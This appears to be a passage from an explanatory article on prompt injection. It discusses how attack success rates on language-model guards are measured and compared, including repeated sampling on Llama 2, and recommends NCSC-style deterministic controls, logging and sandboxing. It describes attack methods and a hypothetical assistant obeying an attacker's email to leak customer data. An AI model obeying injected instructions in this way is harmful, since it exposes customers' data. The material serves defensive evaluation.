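Published reports often omit basic counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents described how the trials depended on each other. In a template for reporting a clean test, Kaur asks for both, as well as the unit of analysis and the number of repeats. Kaur also asks for results on rewordings and on types of attack that the developer kept out of earlier testing.

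### Comparing the result with another guard

Suppose a vendor advertises a rival guard with an attack success rate of 1%. The team measured 0.16% for its own guard, so its guard looks about six times as good. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such a comparison. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

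The vendor may count an attack as successful if any of ten attempts gets through. Its single-attempt rate could then be as low as 0.1%, below the team's figure.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the first, the researchers had generated 392 replies to each prompt and scored only the one that a model rated most harmful, while for the second they had generated one reply per prompt. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

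Resending a prompt unchanged can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attack methods, using about 50 attempts but a different scorer. Anyone who reports success over many attempts should therefore also report the success rate from resending alone.

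Scoring errors can violate the second condition even when the scorer has the same overall accuracy on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each system and the scorer is 80% accurate on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend publishing the scorer's accuracy separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack method.

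The most reliable way to compare the two guards would be to run both on the same new emails, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of a miss. If that isn't possible, detailed logs may let someone recalculate the rates on a common basis. Red teaming that aims only to find examples of failure doesn't need to meet these requirements, because it can succeed without producing a rate.

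### When the required rate is too low to test

Suppose the company decides that at most 1 attack in 100,000 may lead to a leak. A clean test would need 299,572 independent attacks to support the claim that the guard alone meets this limit, which would cost about $6 million at $20 each. For rates this low, Kaur recommends reporting that clean tests can't establish the claim at a feasible scale, and stating what other evidence the developer relies on.

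The team could gather some of that evidence in production by mixing 50 new test attacks into the live traffic every day, which would show how the guard performs as load and software change. After a year without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would be about 1 in 6,000, provided that the attacks were independent and the miss rate stayed the same. The daily tests would help the team notice when the guard gets worse, but the bound would still be far above 1 in 100,000.

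Reading random emails that the guard labelled safe would be even less efficient. If 1 email in 10,000 is an attack and the guard misses 1% of attacks, only about one in a million of those emails is a missed attack. It is better to look for the consequences of an attack, such as the assistant trying to send data to an unfamiliar address. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity. The logs may include the model's full inputs and outputs and its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal an attempt before it succeeds.

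Such evidence can arrive too late to prevent harm. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned after several incidents in 2026 that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough".

### Limiting the damage without a model

David C argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. SQL injection has a reliable remedy because parameterised queries keep an attacker's data separate from the developer's commands. A language model processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. David C therefore advises developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do, instead of only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

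A model processing text from someone should have only that person's privileges. The company can enforce this in ordinary software. While the assistant handles a customer's email, the database returns only that customer's orders, and the mail server sends replies only to the address on the customer's account. Neither control depends on how the guard labels the email. If an attacker's email gets past the guard and the assistant obeys it, the attacker can obtain only their own orders.

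The rule is harder to apply when a customer forwards an attacker's message, because the email then has the customer's privileges but contains the attacker's text. The assistant could not send the customer's orders to the attacker, but it could still put false information in its reply.

The NCSC gave similar advice for AI agents in August 2026, while it was still preparing formal guidance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should not rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because attackers can bypass them. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the agency also recommends that organisations run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that controls what they can reach, and always be able to halt them immediately.

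These controls also block some legitimate work. A customer who wants an invoice sent to an accountant would need an employee's approval. If the company receives 2,000 emails a day and 3% of them contain such a request, employees have to review 60 a day, which takes two hours at two minutes each. Reviewers who rarely see an attack may start approving requests without reading them properly. Detailed logs cost money to store and contain customers' private messages.

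Someone has to build and maintain the controls too. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, which sells security products, told Professional Security that operating an agent with oversight and guardrails is "quite a bit of work", and that nobody budgets for monitoring agents as closely as human users. Parikh gave no figures, and Checkmarx has a commercial interest in this view.

Deterministic controls can also fail, for example if a developer sets the wrong database permissions, but developers can reproduce such a failure and check that they have fixed it.

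David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. In that case, the company could let the assistant draft replies without access to customer data, and have employees add the order details and send the replies.
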